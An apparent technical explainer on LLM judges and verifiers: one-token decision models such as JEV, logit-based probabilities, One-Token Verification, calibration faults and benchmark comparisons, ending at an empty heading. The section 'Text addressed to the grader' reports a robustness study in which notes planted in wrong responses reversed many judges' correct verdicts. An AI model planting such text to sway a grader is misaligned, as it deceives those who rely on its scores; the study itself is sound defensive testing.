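A decision model takes a text and a question with fixed options and returns a probability for every option in one pass, without generating any text. The best-known example is JEV, a commercial judge made by TypeSafe AI. Almeida (2026) announced it for the company in September 2026 in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, and called the new category "System One" models, a reference to fast, automatic judgement.

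*Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes the three kinds of question JEV accepts. A yes/no question returns the probability that a statement is true, a choice question returns a probability for each option, and a score question returns a position on a scale whose levels the user describes. One request can contain many questions about the same text, which the model answers in parallel. JEV can still give the wrong label a high probability, although Almeida writes that it can't hallucinate because it never produces free text.

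TypeSafe hasn't published JEV's weights or training method, but an ordinary language model can do much the same job. Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, label the options A, B, C and so on, turn reasoning off, and read the logits of those letters at the last position in the prompt. If z(k) is the logit for option k, its probability is

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

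where the sum covers only the available options. With two options, this is the normalised Yes or No score with letters in place of words. On a combined measure of accuracy and calibration, an open model called Gemma 4 31B scored 79.6 this way without further training, against 80.1 for JEV.

So a decision model and a one-token prompt can use the same computation. The specialised models mainly add training on decisions and a convenient interface. Geuter and colleagues raised Gemma's score to 89.0 by training a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights, together with the layer that reads the answer letters. Training that last layer alone helped little or not at all, which suggests the gain came from changing how the model processes the text. Not every decision model is built on a large generator, though. *Beveridge* (2026) describes one with 0.4 billion parameters that uses an encoder,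 a network that reads text but doesn't write it.

The wording of the question matters here too. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tried three arrangements with 14 decision models, whose accuracy on JudgeBench ranged from 66.6% to 84.6% when they simply chose between two responses:

- In the pairwise version, the model sees the request and both responses and chooses A or B. The result averages both presentation orders.
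- In the checklist version, the model answers six general yes/no questions about one response, on points such as correctness and completeness, plus three to six questions that another model wrote for that prompt. The score is the average logit of the answers.
- In the reference version, GPT-5.6 writes a short answer once per prompt, and the decision model judges whether the response's final answer agrees with it.

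Averaging logits gives extra weight to near-certain answers. Two checks with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.20 average about 0.60, but averaging their logits and converting back to a probability gives 0.83. One very confident pass can hide a failed check, so when every check is essential, it may be safer to use the lowest probability.

### One-Token Verification

A verifier that reads a finished solution has to reprocess all the text the solver has already processed. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* by checking the solution from inside the solver. The one token in the method's name is an extra input, and the output is a number rather than a one-token verdict in the usual sense.

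As a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Zhuang and colleagues insert a special "token of truth" after any part of the solution. The token switches on an adapter, and the model processes it in one forward pass using the cache. A small network then converts the token's final internal state into a score from 0 to 1. The adapter is otherwise off, so the solver works exactly as before. Because the score isn't read from the probability of a word such as "correct" or "wrong", the model's general tendency to use that word can't distort it.

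For training, they sampled eight solutions per problem and labeled each one by its final answer. They then gave every token a target that moves in a straight line from 0.5 to the final label:

target at token t = 0.5 + (y − 0.5) × t / T

T is the length of the solution, and y is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. Halfway through a wrong solution, the target is 0.25. These targets don't mark where an error occurs, so a solution that is perfect until its last line gets the same falling targets as one that goes wrong immediately.

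The main test used problems from the AIME, an American maths competition. The solver generated 128 solutions to each problem, and a vote among them decided the final answer. The weighted methods dropped the lower-scoring half of the solutions and gave higher-scoring ones more weight in the vote.

| Voting method | Qwen3-4B, 2024 | Qwen3-4B, 2025 | DAPO-Qwen-32B, 2024 | DAPO-Qwen-32B, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
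| Unweighted | 75.4% | 66.5% | 66.7% | 41.8% |
| Weighted by Yes or No probability | 79.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 42.6% |
| Weighted by One-Token Verification | 83.3% | 69.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% |

The Yes or No probability came from asking the solver whether its own answer was correct. The trained adapter did better in every column. However, each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of eight points means two or three more problems solved.

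Choosing the single highest-scoring solution worked much less well. With Qwen3-4B on the 2025 problems, this approach reached 53.9% with One-Token Verification and 66.5% with Math-Shepherd, a separate verifier trained to score individual steps. One-Token Verification's scores are more useful when many of them count toward a vote.

The method can also score unfinished solutions, so a system can stop the weak ones early. One scheme dropped the lower-scoring half after every 300 tokens, which cut the text generated by almost 90%. On the 2024 problems, Qwen3-4B scored 67.0% with this scheme and 73.4% when it finished all 128 solutions and kept the highest-scoring one. Early stopping may also favour short solutions, because the training targets rise faster in a short correct solution than in a long one.

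This approach needs access to the solver's weights and cache, which rules out most hosted models. The adapter is also specific to one solver, whereas a prompted verifier can check text from any source.

### Common faults in reading probabilities

#### Different spellings of the same label

Tokenizers usually treat "Yes", "yes" and " Yes" with a leading space as different tokens. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.30 to "Yes", 0.25 to "yes", 0.40 to "No" and 0.02 to "no". If we read only the capitalised forms, the normalised score for Yes is 0.43 and the verdict is No. If we add up the variants first, the score is 0.57 and the verdict is Yes.

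It is best to print the most likely tokens for a few dozen prompts and add up the probabilities of all forms that clearly mean the same thing. Some labels take more than one token. "Incorrect", for example, may begin with a token that many other words share, so the probability of that first token isn't a reliable score. For such labels, *UniJev* multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens to get the probability of the full sequence.

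#### A lean towards one label

A model may give "Yes" or "A" too much probability regardless of the candidate. If this bias adds the same amount to the logit for "Yes" every time, candidates keep their order, so best-of-N selection still works, but a threshold of 0.5 will accept too many of them.

When a model compares two candidates, the effect of their order varies a lot from model to model. In Subramanian's tests of decision models, reversing the order changed 7.7% to 12.9% of JudgeBench verdicts for the strongest models and 38.6% for the small Kev-4B. Averaging the probabilities over both orders, as Li and colleagues do with JEV, reduces the effect. If candidate A gets 0.70 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, the average is 0.55, a much weaker preference than 0.70. For a single candidate, we can average the probability of "correct" over two calls, with the letter A meaning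 "correct" in one and "incorrect" in the other.

#### Probabilities that tie again

Rounding can bring back the ties that probabilities were meant to remove. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* found that JEV's output comes in steps of 0.01, so scores of 0.996 and 0.999 would probably both appear as 1.00. In the tests by Li and colleagues, JEV's confidence was exactly 1 on 2,332 of 4,850 items.

Scores can also saturate without rounding. On robot videos, Kwok and colleagues found that a method using the probability of "True" reached almost 1.0 very early in a task and then stopped distinguishing progress from failure. A graded scale kept more of the difference. The code that Geuter and colleagues released deliberately moves any yes/no probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to either 0.199 or 0.801. This doesn't change the verdict, but it erases the ranking among uncertain candidates.

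#### Thresholds that don't transfer

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct overconfident probabilities. It divides every logit by a number T before converting the logits into probabilities. A T above 1 moves the probabilities towards an even split without changing which label is most likely. Li and colleagues fitted T for JEV on small samples from three benchmarks and got 0.65 for RewardBench, 2.15 for JudgeBench and 4.45 for HaluEval. On a two-label question, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.99 with the RewardBench T and 0.66 with the HaluEval T.

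On new items, the correction improved JEV's probabilities for HaluEval but made them worse for the other two benchmarks, so a threshold of 0.9 can mean quite different things for different kinds of problems.

The form of the question also affects the probability. When Li and colleagues gave JEV the same comparisons as choice questions and as yes/no questions, the probabilities differed by 0.055 on average, and one close verdict changed. The probabilities for "is it A?" and "is it B?" should add up to one, but their sum was off by 0.045 on average. These gaps are small but can still move a candidate across a threshold.

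#### Stated confidence in place of token probability

If we can't see a model's token probabilities, we can ask it to write a number such as "95% confident". That number is generated text and need not match the probability of the verdict token. In *Beveridge*'s comparison, five general language models reported their confidence so poorly that no confidence threshold let a user automate any of the decisions at 95% accuracy.

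Li and colleagues also had the generative judges write out their probabilities. Of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors, 53% on RewardBench and 68% on JudgeBench came with a stated probability of at least 0.9. For JEV, which returns its own label probabilities, 21% and 12% of errors had a probability that high. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using stated rather than token probabilities.

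If a provider allows random sampling, we can estimate the hidden probability by asking for the one-token verdict many times and counting how often "Yes" appears. With 100 calls and a true probability of 0.95, the standard error is about 0.02. Around 20 calls are usually enough to distinguish 0.95 from 0.55, but each call reprocesses the whole problem and candidate unless the provider stores the prompt.

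## How reliable one-token verdicts are

A verdict probability is useful only if the verdict is usually right. Two large studies from autumn 2026 measured the accuracy of decision models, which return every verdict without writing anything first. These models are nearly as accurate as far more expensive judges when the evidence is visible in the text, but they do much worse when they have to work out the answer.

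### JEV against sixteen other judges

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li and colleagues compared JEV with fourteen generative models and two reward models on 5,172 judgments. These included 1,500 RewardBench pairs, 350 JudgeBench pairs, 3,000 HaluEval answers to check against supplied evidence, 150 multiple-choice replies to compare with a trusted answer, and 172 easy controls. Each generative judge returned a verdict and a probability for every label, with no rationale. However, ten of the fourteen could reason in hidden tokens first, most at a low effort setting, so their verdicts weren't strictly one-token.

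| Judge | Hidden reasoning | RewardBench | JudgeBench | HaluEval | Fee per 1,000 verdicts | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.13 | None | 92.5% | 78.6% | 87.3% | $0.04 | 0.15 s |
| GPT-4.1 mini | None | 89.1% | 64.0% | 86.1% | $0.39 | 0.55 s |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 90.9% | 71.7% | 86.5% | $1.95 | 0.58 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Low effort | 92.1% | 76.0% | 83.7% | $0.51 | 0.87 s |
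| GPT-5.6 Sol | Low effort | 92.9% | 93.1% | 89.9% | $6.09 | 1.74 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | Low effort | 92.5% | 93.1% | 88.4% | $12.18 | 1.89 s |

JEV was right on 88.3% of the 4,850 judgments from these three benchmarks, which ranked it eighth among the fifteen language-model judges. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that Li and colleagues used as their main comparison, scored 1.7 points higher but cost 277 times as much.

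JEV looks better in the pooled figure than it would on a harder mix, because only 350 of the 4,850 items come from JudgeBench. On JudgeBench alone, JEV trailed GPT-6 by 14.6 points. All four generative judges without hidden reasoning scored below JEV there, but so did four of the ten with it, so hidden reasoning doesn't fully explain the ranking.

The gap between JEV and GPT-6 varied by skill. JEV was within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality, refusals of harmful requests and whether supplied evidence supported an answer. It trailed by 7.0 points on expert knowledge, 12.9 on code, 14.3 on maths and 27.6 on logic puzzles, where it scored 68.4% to GPT-6's 95.9%. Li and colleagues describe this as a split between verdicts a judge can read directly from the text and verdicts it must derive. Code problems include both kinds. Both models scored at least 99% on RewardBench pairs where the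 bug was visible in the program, but JEV was 21.4 points behind on JudgeBench's competitive programming problems, where the judge has to trace what the code does.

JEV and GPT-6 differed mainly on moderately hard items. When all thirteen of the other language-model judges were right, JEV scored 99.8% and GPT-6 99.7%. When six to nine of the thirteen were wrong, JEV scored 40.8% and GPT-6 56.1%. Of the 3,741 items that at least twelve of the others got right, JEV missed only 19 and GPT-6 missed 25.

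JEV did worse than GPT-6 on HaluEval because it rejected more of the correct answers, 5.6% compared with 2.9%. Both models accepted about a fifth of the answers labeled as hallucinated.

Many of those labels were wrong. In a subset of 990 items, a member of the research team reviewed every item where JEV's or GPT-6's verdict differed from the label. The reviewer saw neither the labels nor the verdicts, and agreed with the judges on 24 of the 26 HaluEval items where both judges' verdicts had differed from the label. With corrected labels, JEV scored 95.8% on the subset's 240 HaluEval answers and GPT-6 scored 98.3%.

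The review slightly widened JEV's other gaps with GPT-6. On the 69 JudgeBench items where the two models disagreed, the review favoured GPT-6 on 57 and JEV on one, and left 11 undecided, which widened the gap from 14.6 to 16.0 points. On the 400 RewardBench pairs in the subset, GPT-6's lead grew from 1.3 to 3.0 points, so the tie at 92.5% in the table probably overstates JEV's performance slightly relative to GPT-6's. The RewardBench corrections are the least certain, since a second reading by a language model matched the human reviewer on only 58% of those items. An author settled the disagreements.

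### How far to trust a confident verdict

JEV was more accurate when it was more confident, with confidence measured as the probability it gave to the label it chose. It was right on 55.1% of the items with confidence below 0.6 and on 94.7% of those at 0.9 or above. When the printed confidence was 1, it was right 97.8% of the time, so about one in 45 of these verdicts was wrong or was scored against a wrong reference label.

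Whether JEV's probabilities are better than GPT-6's depends on the benchmark. Li and colleagues compute the Brier score by adding up the squared errors for all labels, so an even guess between two labels scores 0.5, not 0.25. JEV and GPT-6 were almost level on RewardBench (0.113 and 0.115), but GPT-6 was much better on JudgeBench (0.095 against 0.297). On the 240 reviewed HaluEval answers, JEV scored better than GPT-6 with the original labels (0.176 against 0.245) but worse with the corrected ones (0.062 against 0.032). A judge that is confident and right gets a heavy penalty when the label is wrong, so label errors can reverse a comparison of calibration.

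Confidence was no guide to accuracy on open-ended prose when there was no evidence to check it against. On 200 general replies that people had labeled for hallucination, JEV agreed with 53.5% of the labels with an average confidence of 0.91, and GPT-5.4 agreed with 56.0% with an average confidence of 0.96. Both agreement rates were barely better than chance. Using JEV's confidence to identify its errors was no better than guessing (AUROC 0.498).

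Agreement from a second cheap judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Li et al., 2026) compared JEV with three low-priced language models on rubric criteria and found that they repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. Their overall accuracy was also similar to JEV's. When the language models graded a whole rubric at once, eight comparisons with JEV were significant before correction for multiple tests, four favoring JEV and four favoring the language models.

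### Fourteen decision models compared

Subramanian ran 14 decision models, including a newer version of JEV, on eleven benchmarks. The generative judges in this study also returned only a verdict and a probability, but the study tested GPT-5.6 both with and without reasoning. The table shows some of the models' results on JudgeBench (JB) and RewardBench 2 (RB2), with expected calibration error in the last column.

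| Judge | JB, choice | JB, checklist | JB, reference | RB2, choice | RB2, checklist | RB2, reference | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1-ultra | 84.6% | 84.3% | 93.4% | 86.7% | 81.0% | 79.1% | 0.030 |
| DReX-Max | 83.7% | 80.6% | 91.0% | 87.0% | 84.7% | 81.8% | 0.024 |
| JEV 1.14 | 82.3% | 79.1% | 91.4% | 81.7% | 83.0% | 75.4% | 0.019 |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 81.1% | 82.9% | 93.1% | 76.3% | 81.7% | 79.8% | 0.038 |
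| Clef | 76.0% | 77.4% | 91.0% | 73.7% | 81.7% | 75.8% | 0.132 |
| Kev-4B | 66.6% | 68.3% | 88.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% | 68.5% | 0.058 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4% | – | – | 82.7% | – | – | 0.075 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 93.1% | – | – | 87.8% | – | – | 0.038 |

On all five benchmarks that ask for a plain choice between responses, five of the 14 models, including JEV, were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 without reasoning. GPT-5.6 with reasoning was well ahead on JudgeBench. This suggests that much of JEV's deficit in the first study came from being compared with models that could reason. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model also improved with reasoning, from about 66% to 84% on JudgeBench.

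Training a model on decisions also makes its verdicts more reliable. Subramanian compared Kev-4B with its base model, reading both models' verdicts from the probabilities of the answer labels. Training raised accuracy on LLMBar from 49.9%, which is chance, to 71.8%, and reduced calibration error from 0.204 to 0.058. The difference was smaller with a larger base model. Li and colleagues found that the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 scored 83.5% on their public judgments without decision training, while nine trained versions scored between 85.2% and 89.0%. A good general model can therefore reach most of this accuracy with a plain prompt.

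#### What checklists add

Splitting the verdict into a checklist of yes/no questions mainly helped the weaker models. It raised accuracy by 8 to 17 points for four of them on LLMBar and by 11 to 14 points for four on RewardBench 2. Kev-4B and pplx-flash were in both groups. For the five strongest models, the checklist was significantly better than a plain choice only once, improving pplx-decider by 6.9 points on RM-Bench.

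Checklists did not significantly improve any model on JudgeBench. The model that wrote the questions was told not to solve the problem, so when it asked a question such as "is the final answer correct?", the decision model still had to work out the answer itself. A checklist seems to help when a model has trouble comparing two long responses or might otherwise overlook one of the instructions.

#### Calibration across benchmarks

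JEV had the lowest calibration error of any judge in the study, at 0.019. DReX-Max, d1-ultra and a smaller model called d1 scored between 0.024 and 0.031, and the four generative judges between 0.038 and 0.087. GPT-5.6 with reasoning gave more informative probabilities than JEV despite its higher calibration error. It had a better (lower) Brier score, 0.068 against JEV's 0.119 on the usual scale, because it was right more often and gave high probabilities to its correct verdicts.

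Subramanian computed calibration error on several pooled benchmarks, and pooling can hide errors in opposite directions. The earlier version of JEV needed opposite temperature corrections on different benchmarks, so a pooled error of 0.019 doesn't guarantee that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right on any one kind of problem.

### What a reference answer changes

The largest gain in Subramanian's study came from adding a reference answer that GPT-5.6 had worked out in advance, with reasoning. Eleven of the 14 models reached 90.3% to 93.4% on JudgeBench this way, close to the 93.1% that GPT-5.6 scored as a judge with reasoning. Even Kev-4B rose from 66.6% to 88.0%.

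With a reference answer, the verifier can compare answers instead of deriving one. In the cable problem, a verifier given the right answer, $34, only has to check whether 42 matches it, not recalculate the bill. Much of the resulting accuracy comes from GPT-5.6's reasoning, and the decision model will usually repeat any mistake in the reference.

This also explains why such different decision models got similar scores. Accuracy still varied by subject. With references, Kev-4B scored 91% on JudgeBench's maths problems and 93% on reasoning but only 79% on code, perhaps because two correct programs can look quite different.

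A single reference can be used to judge many responses. On 180 PPE problems with one right answer and sixteen responses each, a decision model with a reference ranked a correct response highest 87.2% to 92.8% of the time. GPT-5.6 did so 91.2% of the time when it scored every response with reasoning and 74.4% without reasoning. A reference also nearly removed the effect of writing style. With one, JEV's accuracy on RM-Bench differed by only 0.1 points between pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborate and pairs where the right answer was.

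On RewardBench 2, however, the reference lowered accuracy for the four models that had done best with a plain choice. JEV fell from 81.7% to 75.4%, d1-ultra from 86.7% to 79.1%, DReX-Max from 87.0% to 81.8%, and Mercury-Decide from 84.0% to 82.8%. Eleven of the 14 models did worse with a reference than with a checklist. Many of the benchmark's prompts have no single answer to match, and results for Kev-4B by category show how much this matters:

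- On maths, accuracy was 45% with a plain choice, 73% with a checklist and 80% with a reference.
- On prompts with exact instructions about form, the figures were 45%, 50% and 28%.
- On prompts that test whether a reply stays on topic, they were 93%, 92% and 70%.

A reply can agree with the reference answer and still break a rule about its length or format, so reference answers are best used only for problems where matching the final answer makes a candidate correct.

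Splitting the comparison into two steps brought no further gain. Li and colleagues had JEV extract the final choice from a multiple-choice reply without seeing the reference, then compared that choice with the reference in code. This method agreed with the human labels on 86.0% of 150 replies, compared with 91.3% when JEV compared the reply and reference directly. The sample is too small to rule out that the two methods are equally accurate.

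### Asking directly or measuring surprise

Decision models are trained to give an informative Yes or No. Small general models may lack that training, as Gorbett and Jana (2026) found in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*. They compared two ways of using a verifier that generates no text. They either asked it whether the proposed answer was correct and read the probability of "Yes", or asked nothing and measured how improbable the answer's tokens were under the verifier.

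The measure of surprise is perplexity. The software runs the verifier once over the question and the answer, and records the probability p(t) that the model gave to each answer token t before reaching it. For an answer of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1 / T) × Σ log p(t)).

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the verifier assigns to the answer's tokens. If every token has a probability of 1, the perplexity is 1. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give about 2.8, and a single token with a probability of 0.02 gives 50. High perplexity means the verifier would probably not have written that answer, which is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

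Gorbett and Jana used seven open models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters and paired each answering model with a more accurate verifier. The table gives the average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, where guessing scores 0.5. In the last column, the verifier wrote its own answer and a program checked whether the two answers matched.

| Questions | "Is this answer correct?" | Perplexity of the answer | Match with the verifier's own answer |
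|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.518 | 0.749 | 0.756 |
| TriviaQA with a source text | 0.510 | 0.679 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA without one | 0.526 | 0.761 | 0.789 |
| GSM8K (worked maths solutions) | 0.603 | 0.623 | 0.898 |

On MMLU and TriviaQA, the direct question was little better than guessing, even though the models had relevant knowledge. Perplexity draws on that knowledge because it depends on what the verifier would have answered. For a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question, perplexity is 1 divided by the probability the verifier assigns to that letter.

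The result for maths is much weaker. The two averages on GSM8K are close, and the direct question did better for 6 of the 15 model pairs. Perplexity averages over a whole worked solution, which can hide a single mistake. If the verifier gives 199 tokens a probability of 0.9 and one wrong number a probability of 0.01, perplexity rises only from 1.11 to 1.14. Comparing the solution with the verifier's own answer worked far better, which again shows that a reference helps, but the verifier then has to solve the problem.

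In a separate GSM8K test with eight of the pairs, Gorbett and Jana report 0.463 for the direct question and 0.663 for perplexity. The same eight pairs average about 0.63 and 0.67 in their main results. The perplexity figures agree, but the direct-question figures differ so much that 0.463 is poor evidence that asking directly is worse than guessing.

Direct questions do sometimes work. Kadavath and colleagues got useful answers to a similar question from a 52-billion-parameter model, and when Subramanian asked Kev-4B about one response at a time, it gave the right response the higher score in 69.1% of JudgeBench pairs. Still, these results show that a small model's "Yes" needs to be tested on labeled answers before anyone relies on it.

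Perplexity penalises correct answers with unexpected wording, and it fails when the verifier tends to make the same mistakes as the answering model. When Qwen-7B checked TriviaQA answers from Mistral-7B, which was almost equally accurate, perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.42. Many hosted models also don't return probabilities for text in the prompt, which this method needs.

### Changes that shouldn't affect the verdict

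A reliable verifier should give the same verdict when we change something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses. Subramanian measured three effects of this kind:

| Judge | Verdicts changed by reversing the order | Accuracy lost when the wrong answer is the elaborate one | Correct verdicts reversed by text addressed to the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DReX-Max | 10.6% | 21.7 points | 0.0% |
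| d1-ultra | 9.1% | 19.6 points | 0.4% |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 7.7% | 23.3 points | 4.7% |
| JEV 1.14 | 11.4% | 12.9 points | 23.3% |
| Mercury-Decide | 12.9% | 15.1 points | 49.0% |
| Clef-flash | 26.9% | 33.1 points | 40.4% |
| Kev-4B | 38.6% | 26.0 points | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 9.7% | 11.3 points | 2.3% |

The order figures are for JudgeBench, where GPT-5.6 with reasoning changed only 1.4% of its verdicts. Order matters less on easier material. In tests by Li and colleagues, JEV changed 11.1% of its verdicts on JudgeBench but 3.7% on RewardBench. Of its 95 changed verdicts, 92 had a confidence below 0.9, so a user could have seen that they were doubtful. But about half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's changed verdicts had a confidence of at least 0.9.

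JEV was also slightly sensitive to the wording of its instructions. Its verdict changed in 4 of 48 cases when Li and colleagues paraphrased the instructions, and in none of 96 exact repeats.

#### Elaborate wrong answers

RM-Bench has three versions of every right and wrong answer: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. When Li and colleagues gave JEV two answers in the same style, it scored 85.4%. When the wrong answer was more elaborate than the right one, JEV's score fell to 76.6%, while GPT-6's fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. The score of Skywork, a trained reward model, fell from 87.3% to 70.6%, so this weakness isn't limited to decision models.

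Length alone doesn't seem to be the cause. On JudgeBench pairs with clearly different lengths, JEV chose the longer answer 46% of the time, and the longer answer was right in about half of them. Elaborate style also produces confident mistakes. When JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, its error rate was 1.5% if the more elaborate answer was right and 7.9% if it was wrong.

#### Text addressed to the grader

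Candidates may contain text meant to influence the verdict, especially if they come from a user or from a model trained against the verifier. Subramanian edited the wrong response in each of 300 pairs from JudgeBench and LLMBar to include a short note addressed to the grader. Every judge had instructions to ignore such text. The notes reversed none of DReX-Max's correct verdicts and 49.0% of Mercury-Decide's. The rate was at most 4.7% for five of the decision models and at least 16.7% for the other nine.

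Accuracy was a poor guide to this kind of robustness, since Mercury-Decide was among the most accurate of the 14 models. Size didn't reliably help either, as the rate for the Kev models rose from 23% with 0.8 billion parameters to 36% with 9 billion. The four main generative judges all had rates of 2.3% or below, but a generative Qwen model about the size of Kev-4B reached 77.3%, so the one-token format itself isn't the cause.

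The text appeared only in wrong responses. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when the text was present, probably because the model treated it as a sign of a bad answer. Such a judge might also reject correct responses that contain similar text, which this test can't measure.

Asking checklist questions about one response at a time reduced the rate from 23.3% to 4.9% for JEV and from 49.0% to 19.8% for Mercury-Decide. It slightly raised the rate for Span-02, and with a different text it made DReX-Max more vulnerable, raising its rate from 5.1% to 21.7%. Changing the model or the prompt format therefore calls for a new robustness test.

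## Asking the verifier to reason before its verdict

One-token verdicts are weakest when the verifier has to work something out, such as the total of a bill or the output of a program. A reasoned verdict lets the model do that work in writing. The prompt writer then has to decide when the model reasons, how much of the solution it checks at a time, whether it follows the candidate's argument, and how many checks it writes.

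### Choices in setting up the check

The reasoning has to come before the verdict to have any effect on it. In tests by Feng and colleagues, most judges became less consistent on easy comparisons when the prompt no longer asked for an explanation first. The prompt should also fix the wording of the last line, so that a program can find the verdict however long the reasoning is. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) used a verifier that ended with one of two exact phrases, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones.

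A verifier can check the whole solution in one call, or one step per call with the problem and the earlier steps as context. Checking each step can locate the first mistake, which helps with repairs. When Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the true location of the first mistake and had it rewrite the solution from there, it corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, and made at most 11% of the right ones wrong. Rewriting from a random step corrected only 5% to 22% of the wrong answers.

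The verifier can also solve the problem itself and compare answers, or follow the candidate's argument and check each inference. Solving the problem independently works well when it has one short answer, as Gorbett and Jana found on GSM8K, but it can't show that a proof is valid, because a bad proof can end in a true statement. A capable verifier may also fill a gap in the proof with its own argument and then pass the step. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) uses prompts that forbid the model to accept a step by substituting a different proof. Some checks combine the two approaches. For example, the trained verifier that caught the error in the cable problem went through the candidate's steps in order and recalculated each result.

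The last choice is how many checks to sample. Let x be the problem, y the candidate, c the instruction to check it step by step, and q the final question, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The model first writes a rationale v, which is the text of its check. We then append q and read the probability of "Yes":

score from one rationale = p(Yes | x, y, c, v, q)

With K rationales, v₁ to v_K, the score is the average:

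average score = (1 / K) × Σ p(Yes | x, y, c, vᵢ, q)

Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, but it averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts, and the two methods can disagree. For example, "Yes" probabilities of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45 average 0.62, which is an acceptance, but counting verdicts would give a rejection by two to one.

The model has usually stated its conclusion by the end of a rationale, so the probability of "Yes" tends to be close to 0 or 1, and the average over many rationales is close to the share of checks that accept the candidate. Zhang and colleagues give average scores over 32 rationales for three wrong solutions. The cable solution scored 0.0015, so practically every check rejected it. A solution that forgot to convert 90 minutes into hours scored 0.25, equivalent to 8 acceptances out of 32. A solution with an algebra slip scored 0.438, or about 14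 out of 32, so a single check would have missed the slip almost half the time.

### Generative verifiers

The scores above come from *Generative Verifiers*, in which Zhang and colleagues trained Google's Gemma models as verifiers. They trained a direct version that gives a one-token verdict and a reasoned version that writes out a check first. For GSM8K, the larger Gemini 1.0 Pro produced both the candidate solutions and the checks used for training. It had a reference solution when writing each check, and the researchers kept only the checks that reached the right verdict. The Gemma verifiers had no access to the reference solutions. The researchers also trained the verifiers to generate correct solutions, which improved both versions.

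| Test | One attempt, no verifier | Best-of-N with the reasoned verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Word-list puzzles | 5% | 45.3% |
| GSM8K | 73% | 93.4% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28% | 44.6% |
| MMLU abstract algebra | 37.9% | 53.5% |

The verifier for the last two tests had trained only on grade-school problems, so what it learned carried over to harder ones. But the first column shows results for a single attempt, so the gains include the benefit of having many candidates to choose from. On abstract algebra, a trained classifier that returned only a number reached 50.0% with the same candidates, 3.5 points below the verifier that reasoned first.

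Reasoning probably accounts for much of the difference between the two trained versions. The direct version did about as well as the classifier or slightly better, and the reasoned version did substantially better than both. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the reasoned version also learned from more detailed examples and normally averaged over 32 rationales, while the direct version computed one score.

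Sampling explains part of the gain. On GSM8K, averaging just two rationales was more accurate than using one, and accuracy kept rising with more. But on college mathematics even a single rationale did better than the classifier, so sampling doesn't explain all of the gain. Training also mattered. The trained models beat the larger Gemini 1.0 Pro even when Gemini's verdict came from a vote over 32 step-by-step checks, so these results don't show how much an untrained model would gain from being told to reason.

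Checking the candidates this way took much more computation. On MATH, the reasoned verifier needed only about 5 candidates to match the classifier's accuracy with 32. But at 32 rationales per candidate, that means about 160 written checks instead of 32 short classifier runs.

### BIG-Bench Mistake

Tyen and colleagues tested verifiers without special training on BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle. For four kinds, at least three people marked the first logical mistake in each solution, and they almost always agreed. A program did most of the marking for the fifth kind, which involves closing brackets in the right order. The models saw three worked examples and then located the first mistake in one of three ways:

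- In one call for the whole solution, the model gave the number of the first wrong step, or "No" if there was none.
- In one call per step, it replied Yes or No at once.
- In one call per step, it reasoned first and then replied Yes or No.

GPT-4, the best of the five models, was right 39.8% of the time with one call, 52.9% when asked directly about each step, and 43.4% when asked to reason about each step. Most solutions in the set contain a mistake, so these averages mainly reflect how GPT-4 did on flawed solutions. The table shows the share of sound solutions that it passed.

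| Puzzle | Average number of steps | One call | Direct, per step | Reasoned, per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 88.2% | 82.4% | 58.8% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 82.5% | 82.5% | 80.0% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 53.2% | 46.8% | 27.4% |
| Closing brackets | 24.5 | 98.4% | 78.6% | 13.8% |

Only six of the logical deduction solutions were sound, so that row is weak evidence by itself. But GPT-4 also did badly on the faulty solutions to the same puzzles, and its overall accuracy on them fell from 67.7% with direct questions to 10.3% with reasoning. Direct questions average higher than reasoning per step only because of these puzzles. Without them, reasoning per step averages 51.7% and direct questions 49.2%. On shuffled objects, reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy from 65.3% to 90.7%.

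Tyen and colleagues suggest that sound solutions fail the check more often when the model produces more output, because every call is another chance to report a mistake. This fits the drop in accuracy on sound solutions when moving from a single call to one call per step. But it can't fully explain the further drop when the model reasons before each verdict, because both step methods make the same number of calls. Each check with reasoning must also have been more likely to raise a false alarm.

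### How false alarms add up

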